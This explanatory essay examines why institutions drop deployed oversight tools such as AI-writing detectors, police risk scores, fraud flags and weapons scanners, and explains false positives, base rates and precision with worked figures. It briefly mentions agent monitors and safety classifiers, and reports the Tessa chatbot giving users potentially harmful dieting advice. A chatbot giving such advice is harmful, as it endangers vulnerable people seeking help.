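# Why institutions abandon automated AI oversight tools after deploying them

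## What oversight tools do and what counts as abandoning one

On 11 February 2026, Washington State University told its instructors that it had cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector, software that estimates how much of a student's paper an AI model wrote. The university's vice provost cited false accusations against students as one of the main reasons (Davis, 2026, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*). The university kept Turnitin's plagiarism checker.

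The detector is an oversight tool, meaning software that monitors people, content or AI systems and marks cases for attention or action. Each mark is called a flag. Universities run such tools on essays, welfare agencies on benefit claims, police forces on arrest records and city streets, online platforms on posts, and AI companies on the requests that users send to their models. Over the past fifteen years, many institutions have adopted an oversight tool, used it for months or years, and then dropped it. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) treats abandonment as neither good nor bad in itself. It can take a broken or unethical system out of service, but it can also deprive an institution of a well-designed one that ran into practical trouble.

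### The path of a flag

Most oversight tools work through similar stages, starting with data collection. With Turnitin's detector, a student submits a paper through the course website, and the software takes in the text if it meets a minimum length. Turnitin raised that minimum from 150 words to 300 after its tests showed better accuracy on longer documents.

According to Idaho State University's *Using the Turnitin AI Writing Detection for Faculty*, the software then cuts the paper into overlapping segments of a few hundred words, so that each sentence has some context, and gives every sentence a score between 0 and 1. The instructor gets a percentage for the whole paper.

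A tool flags a case only when its score reaches a threshold, which Turnitin set at 20 per cent. According to Turnitin's *Why is the AI Writing Detection report score showing as *%?*, instructors see an asterisk instead of a number for results from 1 to 19 per cent, and no highlighted passages. The company chose 20 per cent to limit wrong accusations, but a university that weighs the risks differently might prefer 10 or 60.

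The flag then goes to a person, in this case only the instructor. Davis objected to this because students who cannot see the report have no chance to raise a problem with their instructor before they come under suspicion.

After Turnitin flags a paper, the institution decides whether there was misconduct. Under Washington State University's (WSU) *Academic Integrity Best Practices for Instructors*, the instructor must collect evidence and make a reasonable attempt to meet the student and hear the student's account before deciding and reporting. University policy already barred instructors from basing a case on a detector alone. Some instructors used a flag only as a reason to compare the paper with the student's earlier work, according to the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*.

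The last steps are the consequence and the appeal. The student faces a misconduct case, and a hearing board can still find the student not responsible.

Other tools shorten this path. A filter may block a message before anyone has looked at it, and a person reviews it only if the sender complains. How much harm a wrong flag does depends largely on the later stages. An instructor who rereads a flagged paper and finds nothing wrong has lost a few minutes, but an agency that stops someone's benefits because of a flag may have put that person into debt before any appeal begins.

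### Four families of tools

Detectors look for something that is present or has already happened. Examples include Turnitin's detector and ShotSpotter, a network of microphones on poles that picks up possible gunfire and alerts the police.

Content filters also assess content, but they act on it directly. For example, an online platform's filter may hide a post that it classifies as terrorist propaganda. AI companies use a similar tool called a safety classifier, a smaller AI model that checks a larger model's requests or outputs for dangerous content.

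Predictive risk scores estimate how likely a future event is. From 2012, the Chicago police scored people on their chance of becoming the victim or the offender in a shooting. Later versions covered the next 18 months. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), 399,412 people had a score in July 2018. Everyone arrested in the four years before the calculation received a score, whatever the offence, but shooting victims with no arrests did not.

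Fraud flags mark claims or claimants that may be dishonest. Michigan's unemployment agency ran one such system, MiDAS, from 2013 to 2015. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists MiDAS, the Dutch SyRI system and Australia's Robodebt among 61 automated systems that governments paused or cancelled.

Some tools belong to more than one family. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks such as writing and running code. An agent monitor is a system, often an AI model itself, that reviews what the agent does and alerts people, which makes it a detector. A monitor that can also halt the agent works as a filter too.

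### Counting the errors

Suppose a university runs 1,000 papers through a detector and somebody happens to know who really wrote each of them. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the paper | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| The student wrote the paper | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a case the tool flags wrongly, and there are 19 here, all papers that students wrote themselves. A false negative is a case the tool should have flagged but did not, and there are 10. The base rate is the share of all cases that the tool should flag, which is 50 in 1,000, or 5 per cent.

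People often confuse the remaining two measures. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that get flagged, here 19 of 950, or 2 per cent. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 40 of 59, or about 68 per cent. The vendor could truthfully advertise that the detector flags only 2 per cent of honest papers, even though nearly a third of the flagged papers an instructor receives would be honest.

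Changing the threshold shifts papers between the two middle columns. If the university requires a higher score for a flag, the tool flags fewer honest students but misses more AI-written papers. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect.

Real institutions rarely have such a table, because they do not know the truth about every case and have to estimate it. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined the output of Geolitica (formerly PredPol), software that predicts where and when crimes will happen. Of 23,631 predictions for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a precision below half a per cent.

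The figure depends on how the reporters counted. They treated one location during one patrol shift of 11 hours and 15 minutes as a case, and a shorter window would have produced fewer matches. They also excluded the 129 locations that officers had visited, since a patrol car may deter the crime that the software predicted. They could count only reported crimes, and Americans report fewer than half of violent and property crimes to the police. True precision was therefore probably higher, though even three times the measured figure would be less than 1.5 per cent.

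An AI-writing detector's results are harder to check, because often only the student knows who wrote the paper. A false positive may be discovered only if the student contests it and persuades someone.

### Abandonment and its neighbours

Abandonment, in the narrow sense, means that an institution stops using a tool it had put into use. Researchers often define it more broadly. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a decision to stop developing, deploying or using an algorithm because of its actual or potential harms. This definition includes tools that never ran but excludes tools dropped purely to save money. Chappidi and Singh do not require harm, but they too include systems given up during development, and they use "non-development" for proposals that an organisation decided not to build. The narrow sense suits an inquiry into false flags because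 a tool has to be running before it can flag anyone.

Cancelling a tool before launch is therefore a separate matter. Denmark did this with the Gladsaxe model, a child-welfare system, and New Zealand's government did it with predictive modelling to identify children at risk of abuse. Of the 61 cases that Redden and colleagues collected, 31 ended after the system had gone into use, while 18 were bans or moratoriums that they classed as pre-emptive, many of them on facial recognition. Another nine ended after a pilot or test, and these are borderline because a pilot can already flag real people.

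Narrowing means keeping a tool but raising its threshold, shrinking its scope or softening what a flag triggers. Turnitin narrowed its own detector by raising the minimum length and later by hiding scores below 20 per cent, a change that the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin* guide dates to 8 July 2024. A university also narrows the tool when it forbids instructors to rely on a flag alone. Neither step kept Washington State from abandoning the detector. The university acted in the middle of a semester because its subscription was up for renewal, as the WSU Faculty Senate noted.

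Replacement means exchanging one tool for another that does the same job. In January 2019 the Chicago police replaced their original risk score, the Strategic Subject List, with the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, which sorted people into tiers. The same research team at the Illinois Institute of Technology had built both. The police abandoned the programme on 1 November 2019. A count of discontinued products would therefore include two from Chicago that year, although the police gave up this kind of prediction only once.

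That leaves disuse, where staff ignore or bypass a tool that is still switched on.

### Ignored tools and leftover records

Plainfield is a clear case of disuse. Its police department paid $20,500 for the first year of Geolitica and $15,500 for a second, and the software produced about 80 predictions a day. Officers reported visiting 129 of 23,760 predicted locations. Officials told The Markup that even those visits were coincidental, because patrol cars pass most places in a small town anyway. Captain David Guarino doubted that the department had used the software much, "if at all", and said that was why it got rid of it. A retired Plainfield sergeant had described on the company's website how he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the predicted areas, but the visit records fit Guarino's account better. The date the contract was cancelled is therefore a poor guide to when the police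 stopped using the tool, because they may never have used it in practice.

A tool can also keep running after its contract ends. New Bedford, Massachusetts, let its ShotSpotter contract lapse on 30 June, but more than a month later the president of the police union told The New Bedford Light that he had received seven alerts in the past 30 days. The police department was still negotiating with the company, so the city may not have abandoned the system. In San Diego, the contract expired in September 2021. The next month, at the request of the police, the company sent an officer a summary of a shooting with the location and the number of rounds, as South Side Weekly and WIRED established in 2024 from emails. The San Diego police say the equipment has been inoperable since the contract ended.

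Even after an institution turns the software off, its output may stay in the files. Chicago police officers had been citing risk scores in the narrative part of arrest reports since March 2015, and the county sheriff, the state's attorney and the mayor's office had all received some scores by the time the programme closed. In January 2020 the Chicago Office of Inspector General recommended that the police remove the scores from their databases, take references to them out of standing orders, tell commanders that the programme was over and make sure outside agencies no longer had access. The inspector did not report that anyone had acted on an old score after the shutdown. But the police had relied on outdated scores before. They kept using the Strategic Subject List between August 2016 and January 2019, although nobody updated it during that time.

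Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, calls such leftovers "data debris", meaning scores and labels that an organisation files as if they were facts and that still influence decisions after the model is gone. The argument rests more on plausible mechanisms than on observation. One of the paper's two cases is a hiring tool that Amazon dropped after finding it marked down résumés containing the word "women's", and Frimpong concedes that nobody has documented how the company's recruiters worked afterwards.

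The evidence about past decisions is firmer. In most cases where an institution abandoned a deployed algorithm, Johnson and colleagues found no sign that the institution reviewed decisions it had already made with the algorithm's help. Child-welfare investigations stayed closed, and employers did not reconsider applicants they had rejected. The researchers worked from public sources, so they may have missed corrections that institutions made quietly. After protests over A-level grades that an algorithm had assigned, however, the UK's exam boards publicly withdrew all of those grades and issued new ones based on teachers' assessments.

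## What two collections of abandoned systems show

Plainfield and Washington State each gave up a tool for local reasons, and two cases cannot show whether other institutions behave the same way. Two larger collections offer more evidence. One is the set of 61 government systems from Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab, a research group. The other is from Johnson and colleagues, who studied 40 campaigns to make an organisation give up an algorithm, including some that had not succeeded.

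### Why governments cancelled 61 systems

The Data Justice Lab team researched cancelled systems in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand between February and September 2020. The researchers asked academics and campaign groups which cancelled systems they knew of, and searched news reports, government documents and organisations' websites by keyword. They wrote a short account of why each system had ended, listed the causes found in these accounts and counted how often each appeared.

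They then studied 12 cases in more depth, four each in fraud detection, child welfare and policing. The cases included the Illinois child-welfare score, Michigan's MiDAS, Robodebt and SyRI. They read court papers, audits and press coverage, and hoped to interview two or three people with direct experience of each case. Willing people were sometimes hard to find, so they completed only 23 interviews.

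| Cause recorded by Redden and colleagues | Systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Civil society criticism or protest | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the product | 3 |

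The counts add up to 147 because one system could have several causes, on average between two and three.

The most common cause, doubts about effectiveness, is also the one most closely related to false positives, but it includes other problems. North Tyneside, a council in northern England, used software that rated housing benefit claims by risk so that staff could check the risky ones more closely. The council dropped it because it often rated low-risk claims as high-risk, which delayed people's payments. Bristol gave up the same type of tool because it had not saved staff the work that the council expected. The German state of Baden-Württemberg stopped using burglary-prediction software after a four-year trial with disappointing results. All three cases could count as doubts about effectiveness, but only North Tyneside's complaint was about false positives. Redden and colleagues do not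 count false positives separately, so we cannot work out from their figure of 31 how many systems ended because of them.

"Legal action" is a broad category too. In nine of the 19 cases, city councils voted to ban facial recognition or predictive policing. The other ten were legal challenges, of which eight succeeded and one was still pending. In the tenth, the UK Home Office gave up a tool for sorting visa applications before the court could review it.

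Of the 31 systems that governments cancelled after putting them into use, 17 had attracted critical media coverage, and 18 ended as a result of a government review or a legal challenge. If Redden and colleagues coded media coverage the same way throughout, only seven of the other 30 systems had attracted critical coverage. Perhaps a system already in use is harder to cancel, and officials do so only under outside pressure. But the team found many of its cases through the press, so it was less likely to find systems that agencies cancelled quietly. Redden and colleagues also acknowledge that the influence of media coverage on a decision is difficult to establish, especially in older cases.

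### Six phases of a campaign

Johnson and colleagues began with research articles and three databases of AI incidents, took advice from activists and other academics, and searched specifically for cases outside the United States and Europe. They chose 40 cases from a range of fields, each with enough public documentation, and stopped adding cases when new ones raised no new themes. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 algorithms by the time of writing and were still using the other 16.

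The researchers built a timeline for each case and sorted the events into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. A campaign can skip a phase or go back to an earlier one.

Discovery happens when outsiders learn that a system exists or does harm. In February 2017 Pittsburgh began a predictive policing pilot with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, without telling residents. The public found out in October 2018, when the researchers published an evaluation.

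During diagnosis, critics collect evidence about how the system behaves and who made the important design choices. Missouri, for example, had announced that it would use a new algorithm to decide who qualified for home care. Legal aid groups and outside researchers worked with home care nurses, who filled out assessments for 1,200 patients. The results suggested that many people would lose care.

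Dissemination means bringing the criticism to a wider audience. Oregon's Department of Human Services had been piloting a score for the risk of child maltreatment for four years when the Associated Press reported that tools of this type could entrench racial disparities. US Senator Ron Wyden asked the department about bias. The department decided to stop using the score two weeks after the story appeared.

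In the dialogue phase, critics and the system's owner argue in court or on social media. The National Eating Disorder Association in the US ran a chatbot called Tessa. After an activist posted screenshots of Tessa giving potentially harmful dieting advice, a vice president of the association accused the activist of lying and later retracted the accusation.

The owner of a system can repair it, leave it alone or abandon it. Most owners who abandoned an algorithm chose to, though courts and legislatures forced some of them. Legal action was slow and expensive. In Idaho, where an algorithm had cut the care budgets of people with disabilities, their legal team spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of lawyers' time to reach a settlement.

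Death covers what happens afterwards, including compensation and the sale of the same product elsewhere. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care an algorithm had cut, but nothing to hundreds of others in a similar position. After the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, the vendor renamed itself Geolitica and kept selling the product. In 2023 SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property.

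### Fast and slow endings

Some algorithms in the set lasted only days after people discovered the harm, while others lasted years. Johnson and colleagues identify seven factors behind the difference, most of which make institutions slow to abandon oversight tools.

One factor is whether the people affected use the system themselves. Chatbot users can see a bad answer and post it online, but someone with a police risk score may not know it exists, which is why public notice also matters. Access matters too, because anyone can question a chatbot, but an outside auditor cannot freely run families' records through a child-welfare scoring tool.

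Another factor is the procedures that depend on the system. A charity can take down a chatbot overnight, but when courts ruled against algorithms that assessed people's eligibility for care, officials had to quickly find another way to assess them, such as training human assessors. The remaining factors are how visible the criticism is, whether the owner has stated a purpose that critics can dispute, and how ready lawmakers are to act. The researchers found that passing a new ban took far less time than persuading a court to apply an old law.

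The paper gives detailed timelines for three cases. Tessa ran for 15 months, but its shutdown was announced only two days after the viral screenshots. In Pittsburgh, the public learned of the pilot after 20 months. Another 20 months passed before the city said it had ended, and the council banned predictive policing three months later. Jordan launched Takaful, an algorithm for allocating cash assistance, in May 2019. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, began interviewing residents about it in October 2021 and published its findings in June 2023. By then officials had altered the algorithm after complaints, and it was still in use when Johnson and colleagues wrote.

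Pittsburgh's mayor may have paused the pilot six months before the protests that appear to have ended it. Redden and colleagues, drawing on local press reports, date the pause to December 2019. According to Johnson and colleagues, students formed a coalition and started a petition in June 2020, during the protests after the murder of George Floyd, and the city said the same month that the pilot was over. If the December date is right, the June protests may explain the announcement and the later ban, but not the pause. Earlier criticism might explain the pause, since students had been organising and filing records requests since the pilot became public.

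### What the cases cannot prove

Redden and colleagues' collection contains no systems that governments kept, so it can't show on its own whether bad press is linked to cancellation. Reporters had criticised 24 of the 61 systems, or 39 per cent. There would be no link if they had criticised the same share of the surviving systems, and a strong one if they had criticised only 5 per cent of them. Every other cause in the table needs the same comparison.

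Johnson and colleagues do have a comparison group in the 16 algorithms still in use. But critics had called for the withdrawal of all 40, and the researchers favoured well-documented cases. The set can therefore suggest why some campaigns succeed and others do not, but it provides little evidence about tools that nobody campaigned against. The 24 abandoned algorithms also do not show that institutions abandon 60 per cent of such tools. The paper describes highly visible cases as "significantly more likely" to get a timely response, based on a qualitative reading of selected cases.

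The totals also depend on what counts as one system. Johnson and colleagues count PredPol once and treat it as abandoned because at least one police force dropped it, although dozens of forces had used it. Redden and colleagues count its cancellations in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, separately. They also count facial recognition bans city by city, so similar votes in many American cities add heavily to their total.

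Both teams had to rely largely on what institutions said in public. The Los Angeles police chief said his force was dropping PredPol because of the financial strain of Covid-19. A coordinator of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which had campaigned against the software for years, thought the group's organising had prompted the decision. Both may be right, since a police chief who has to make cuts may well start with the most controversial contract. Police in Durham, England, said only that the model behind their reoffending score "was no longer being supported". Johnson and colleagues found that relatively few owners publicly explained why they had abandoned a system, and they suspect finances and shareholder pressure played a larger part than public statements indicate.

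Both collections include systems that aren't oversight tools. Roughly half of the 40 algorithms in Johnson and colleagues' collection flag people or events for attention. The others include four chatbots, Zoom's virtual backgrounds and software that recommends rents to landlords. The Data Justice Lab's list includes a Canadian payroll system, an Australian health-record project and a plan to reschedule Boston's school buses. This mixture matters most for the findings about how quickly systems were abandoned, because the quickest cases involved chatbots, which have little in common with fraud-detection or police risk-scoring tools.

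At least seven cases appear in both collections, including SyRI, Pittsburgh's pilot and the A-level grading algorithm, so the two together cover fewer than 101 separate cases.

### Newer evidence from 2025 and 2026

The largest update comes from Chappidi and Singh, who in October 2025 searched one of the incident databases that Johnson and colleagues had used, which by then held 2,109 entries. They looked for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped" in the descriptions of how organisations had responded, and found 143 entries. They then removed those where the organisation had only modified the system, had brought it back or had never used AI. That left 91 abandoned systems, 77 of which organisations had dropped after deployment. Ethical concerns contributed in 81 of the 91 cases, and a shortage of money, staff or computing power contributed in four.

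The researchers also surveyed people who build or manage AI systems, and the results were very different. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects and five more that the respondents thought their organisations should have abandoned. Development problems, such as poor data or weak performance, were a factor in 14 of these 17 cases, lack of resources in nine and ethical concerns in three. One respondent, who had worked on a system to identify fraudulent cryptocurrency users, reported trouble labelling the data and establishing which users were fraudulent.

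The contrast suggests that the causes researchers find depend on where they get their cases. An incident database records public harm, so ethical objections will dominate it, while an insider knows about the budget. But the two sets also differ because most of the surveyed projects ended before deployment, when the public had little to object to. The survey is also tiny, and the researchers recruited participants through professional networks. It is still a reason to doubt that money matters in only four of 91 cases, but it does not prove that money is why most deployed tools are abandoned.

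Another collection, *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), includes several of the same cases as Johnson and colleagues, so it is only partly independent, but it follows some of them further. The New York police banned the use of Clearview AI, a facial recognition service, in 2020. The city's police and fire departments later came under scrutiny for getting around internal bans on facial recognition to identify a protester, and in June 2025 a judge dismissed the resulting case, citing surveillance misconduct.

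Public registers of AI systems could eventually provide the missing comparison, because they can list running and retired tools side by side. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes the register of one Dutch municipality, which has 18 algorithmic systems in use and has decommissioned two. One of those two monitored improper waste disposal.

The US federal inventory is far larger and covers AI of every kind, from office assistants to fraud detection. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 the year before, although FedScoop notes that most were still in pilots or earlier stages.

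According to MeriTalk, the Department of Veterans Affairs alone listed 367 uses of AI in 2025. It had retired 72 of them, more than Redden and colleagues found on three continents. But the department's "retired" category combines tools that it stopped using with projects that it stopped developing. It could have abandoned anywhere from none of the tools it had ever deployed, if all 72 ended in development, to about a third, if all 72 had been in use, since another 138 were still running.

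## Why an accurate tool can produce mostly false flags

Doubts about effectiveness were the most common reason for cancellation among the systems Redden and colleagues listed. A tool can raise such doubts even if it is right about nearly every case it examines. When what it looks for is rare, wrongly flagging even a small share of innocent cases can produce more false flags than true ones.

### From error rates to precision

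Precision depends on the base rate, the false positive rate and the true positive rate, which is the share of real cases that the tool flags. In the invented example of 1,000 papers, the detector flagged 40 of the 50 AI-written papers, so its true positive rate was 80 per cent.

Call the base rate b, the true positive rate t and the false positive rate f. A share b of all cases is real, and the tool flags a share t of those, which gives b × t correct flags. The remaining share, 1 − b, is innocent, and the tool flags a share f of it, which gives (1 − b) × f wrong flags. Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags:

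precision = (b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

For the 1,000 papers, b × t is 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.04, and (1 − b) × f is 0.95 × 0.02, or 0.019. Dividing 0.04 by the sum of the two, 0.059, gives 68 per cent, the same figure as before. The formula is a form of Bayes' theorem.

Correct flags outnumber false ones only if b × t is larger than (1 − b) × f, where b is the base rate (the share of cases that are real), t is the share of real cases the tool flags, and f is the false positive rate (the share of innocent cases it flags). When real cases are rare, 1 − b is close to 1, so the false positive rate has to be lower than the base rate. If one case in 10,000 is real, a tool that wrongly flags one innocent case in 1,000 will raise about ten false flags for every correct one, even if it catches every real case.

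Stefan Axelsson, a Swedish computer scientist, gave an early account of this problem for one kind of oversight tool, intrusion detection software, which searches a computer system's logs for break-ins. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) begins with a medical test that is right 99 per cent of the time, for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. In a million people, the test would correctly identify 99 of the 100 who are sick but also flag 9,999 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

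Axelsson then imagined a small office network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70 per cent of intrusions at the same false positive rate, that share would fall only slightly, to 58 per cent. But if the false positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2 per cent of alarms would be real even if the detector caught every intrusion.

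Accuracy, meaning the share of all cases that a tool gets right, hides this problem. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.998 per cent of the events on Axelsson's network.

### OpenAI's text classifier

OpenAI released a free tool for recognising AI-written text on 31 January 2023 and withdrew it on 20 July because of its low accuracy. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the tool labelled 26 per cent of the AI-written texts and 9 per cent of the human-written texts in a test set as likely AI-written. Later detectors have different error rates, but OpenAI published both of the rates that the formula needs.

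The table shows what those rates would mean for 1,000 texts.

| Share of texts written by AI | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 3 | 89 | 3 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 26 | 81 | 24 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 130 | 45 | 74 per cent |

The classifier is the same in every row. A teacher whose students rarely used AI would have received mostly false flags, while a website full of machine-written reviews might have found the same tool fairly reliable. At a base rate of about 26 per cent, half the flags would be correct.

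These results depend on the test set, which OpenAI called a "challenge set" of English texts. If those texts were harder to classify than ordinary writing, the classifier may have done better in everyday use. OpenAI also warned users not to base decisions mainly on the classifier's output.

### A fraud check on telephone claims

In March 2025 the US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, announced that people could no longer claim them by phone. It soon reversed the decision and chose to screen phone claims instead. In its launch notice, the agency said the tool would look for unusual patterns in a person's account and that anyone it flagged would have to prove their identity in person (Social Security Administration, 2025). The screening began on 14 April.

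Within about a month, the tool had screened more than 110,000 claims and flagged less than 1 per cent of them. Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA* (2025) reported from internal documents that two of the screened claims had a high probability of being fraudulent, though neither was certain.

That means the tool raised at most about 1,100 flags. If it raised 1,000 and two were correct, its precision would be 0.2 per cent. If it raised only 200, precision would be 1 per cent. The false positive rate would be below 1 per cent in both cases. With only two frauds to find among 110,000 claims, three false flags would be enough to make most of the tool's flags wrong.

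An internal Social Security Administration memo, *Strengthening Identity Assurance* (9 May 2025), gives an even lower count. Deputy commissioner Stephen Evangelista wrote that staff had not yet found a high probability of fraud in any flagged case. The agency released the memo in December 2025 in response to a records request. The two counts may come from different dates or drafts, but precision was very low by either count.

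The delays came from a requirement to hold every telephone retirement claim for up to three business days while the tool ran, not from the false flags. Evangelista wrote that the hold had cut field offices' ability to process the claims on time by 25 per cent, and he recommended ending it.

The agency ended the hold on 17 May but kept the screening. According to AARP's *Social Security Drops 3-Day Hold on Benefit Claims by Phone*, an official said staff had refined the criteria and still checked all telephone claims. The agency had therefore narrowed the check, although some headlines could give the impression that it had stopped checking. The hold also explains only part of the agency's backlog. Pending claims for retirement and survivor benefits and Medicare rose from about 364,000 in September 2024 to 597,000 in April 2025, and the hold applied for only the last two weeks or so of that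 period. A union official told AARP that a staff shortage was the biggest cause.

Confusing two percentages had helped make phone fraud look common. In March 2025 an engineer from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, said on television that 40 per cent of calls to change direct deposit details came from fraudsters. Government Executive reported that the agency had actually found that 40 per cent of direct deposit fraud involved phone calls. The second figure does not measure how many callers are dishonest. If 100 frauds a year involve the phone and a million honest people also call, about 0.01 per cent of calls are fraudulent, even if those 100 make up 40 per cent of all fraud.

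### Weapons scanners in the subway

In the summer of 2024, New York police tested walk-through scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days. The manufacturer, Evolv, says the scanners use sensors and AI to tell weapons from harmless items. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports 2,749 scans, 118 false positives, 12 knives and no guns.

The police reported a false positive rate of 4.29 per cent, which is the 118 false flags divided by all the scans. Dividing only by scans of people without weapons, as the definition requires, barely changes the rate. If all 12 knives count as correct flags, the tool's precision was 12 out of 130, or 9 per cent. But the police would not say whether any of the knives were illegal, and a Legal Aid Society lawyer told CBS News that the lack of arrests suggested they were legal (*NYC's subway weapons scanning pilot program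 "objectively a failure," critics say*). If the tool was meant to find only guns and illegal knives, its precision may have been zero.

The Legal Aid Society called the trial "objectively a failure". The false alarms support that view better than the absence of guns does. Suppose one rider in 10,000 carries an illegal gun, an invented figure. On average, 2,749 scans would then include about 0.27 guns, so even a perfect scanner would most likely find none. At the same base rate and the trial's false positive rate, police would have to stop about 430 innocent riders for every gun. Scanning a million riders a day would have produced about 43,000 false alarms daily.

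City officials said the scanners deterred criminals, and the police pointed out that no shootings had happened at stations using them. But violent crime in the subway is rare, so a month without a shooting at 20 stations would not be surprising even without scanners.

The trial was free and ended on schedule. City & State's *The results are in! Evolv gun scanners recover zero guns in subways* (2024) reported that the police had not signed a contract with Evolv. Like other pilots, the trial is a borderline case of abandonment. The police told CBS News that they were also looking at similar products from other companies.

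### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false flags but increases misses, because the scores of honest and AI-written work overlap. A student's own writing, if its style is very regular, may score higher than another student's lightly edited AI text. Any threshold low enough to catch the AI text would then also flag the honest work.

Axelsson describes two extreme detectors. One flags everything, so its true and false positive rates are both 100 per cent. The other flags nothing, so both rates are 0 per cent. Each threshold in between gives a different pair of rates, and plotting these pairs produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold moves a tool along its curve. Finding more real cases without more false flags requires a better tool, which has a different curve.

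OpenAI had already set its classifier's threshold high to limit false positives, which helps to explain why it missed 74 per cent of AI text. If 10 per cent of the texts checked were AI-written, the false positive rate would have had to fall from 9 per cent to about 0.3 per cent for 90 per cent of the flags to be correct. This assumes the classifier would still catch 26 per cent of AI text, but raising the threshold further would have lowered that share too.

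A school that used Evolv's scanners lowered the threshold instead, making the system more sensitive. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, accused Evolv of making false claims about its product. According to the FTC, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and someone then stabbed a student with it. After school officials increased the sensitivity, the false alarm rate rose to 50 per cent. If this means half of everyone scanned, a school with 1,000 unarmed pupils would stop about 500 of them every morning.

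The right threshold depends on which mistake does more harm, and engineers cannot determine that from the scores alone. After a stabbing, a school may well prefer doing 500 searches to missing one knife.

### When test results do not carry over

A vendor measures error rates on a particular set of cases, and an institution may use the tool on very different ones. OpenAI warned that its classifier was unreliable on texts shorter than 1,000 characters and on computer code, and that it worked much worse in languages other than English. It could also be extremely confident in wrong predictions on text very unlike its training data. An average error rate is a poor guide to the tool's accuracy in a class where many students write short answers.

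Evolv's scanners can have very different false positive rates in different places. Hell Gate, a New York news site, obtained records of a seven-month trial at Jacobi Medical Center, a public hospital in the Bronx. About 194,000 people passed through the scanners, which raised just over 50,000 alarms. Around 43,800 were false, 7,027 were for law enforcement officers, presumably carrying their service weapons, and 295 fell into neither group. That makes the false positive rate about 23 per cent, more than five times the subway figure. The scanners' sensitivity settings may have differed between the hospital and the subway, and so may what people were carrying.

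Precision at the hospital also depends on whether an officer's gun counts as a correct flag. If it does, about 14 per cent of the alarms were correct. For a hospital that only wants to stop other armed people, precision was at most 0.6 per cent, assuming all 295 remaining alarms were for real weapons.

Evolv's chief executive had warned against using the scanners in the subway, according to City & State (2024). In schools, the scanners flagged laptops, binders and water bottles, which pupils carry every day.

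A tool can also become less accurate after a test because conditions change. OpenAI noted that people could edit AI-written text to escape detection, which would lower the true positive rate without reducing false flags on honest writers. Axelsson's longer version of the argument, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), describes a related weakness in a test of intrusion detectors for the US military. The testers used new kinds of attack in the final round, and the detectors caught far fewer of them. False alarm rates did not rise to match, but Axelsson suspected this was because the ordinary traffic had stayed the same. The test had not measured how the detectors would react to new kinds of harmless activity.

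Some tests may be unreliable simply because the vendor influenced them. According to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), the FTC alleged that Evolv advertised a test report as fully independent after helping to design the experiment and working with the testers to remove negative findings. Evolv agreed to a settlement that bars it from misrepresenting its test results.

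### Errors that nobody discovers

An institution can replace only some of the vendor's figures with its own. If it investigates every flag and reaches the right answer, it knows the tool's precision. When real cases are rare, it can also estimate the false positive rate closely, because almost all cases are innocent. But it can't calculate the true positive rate without knowing how many real cases the tool missed, and nobody investigates the cases the tool didn't flag.

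Suppose both of the suspicious telephone claims were fraudulent. The tool caught every fraud if those were the only two among the 110,000 claims, but only 1 per cent if there were 198 others. The number of flags and their precision would be the same either way, so neither shows how many frauds the tool missed. The school learned about its missed knife only because of the stabbing, and New York's police had no way to count guns that passed through the scanners without setting off an alarm.

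Checking a random sample of unflagged cases would help show what the tool misses, but it takes a lot of work when real cases are rare. If one in every 10,000 unflagged claims is fraudulent, investigators would need to examine about 30,000 of them to expect to find three frauds. Testers can also send known cases through, such as an officer carrying a gun, but this only measures how well the tool detects the weapons the testers chose.

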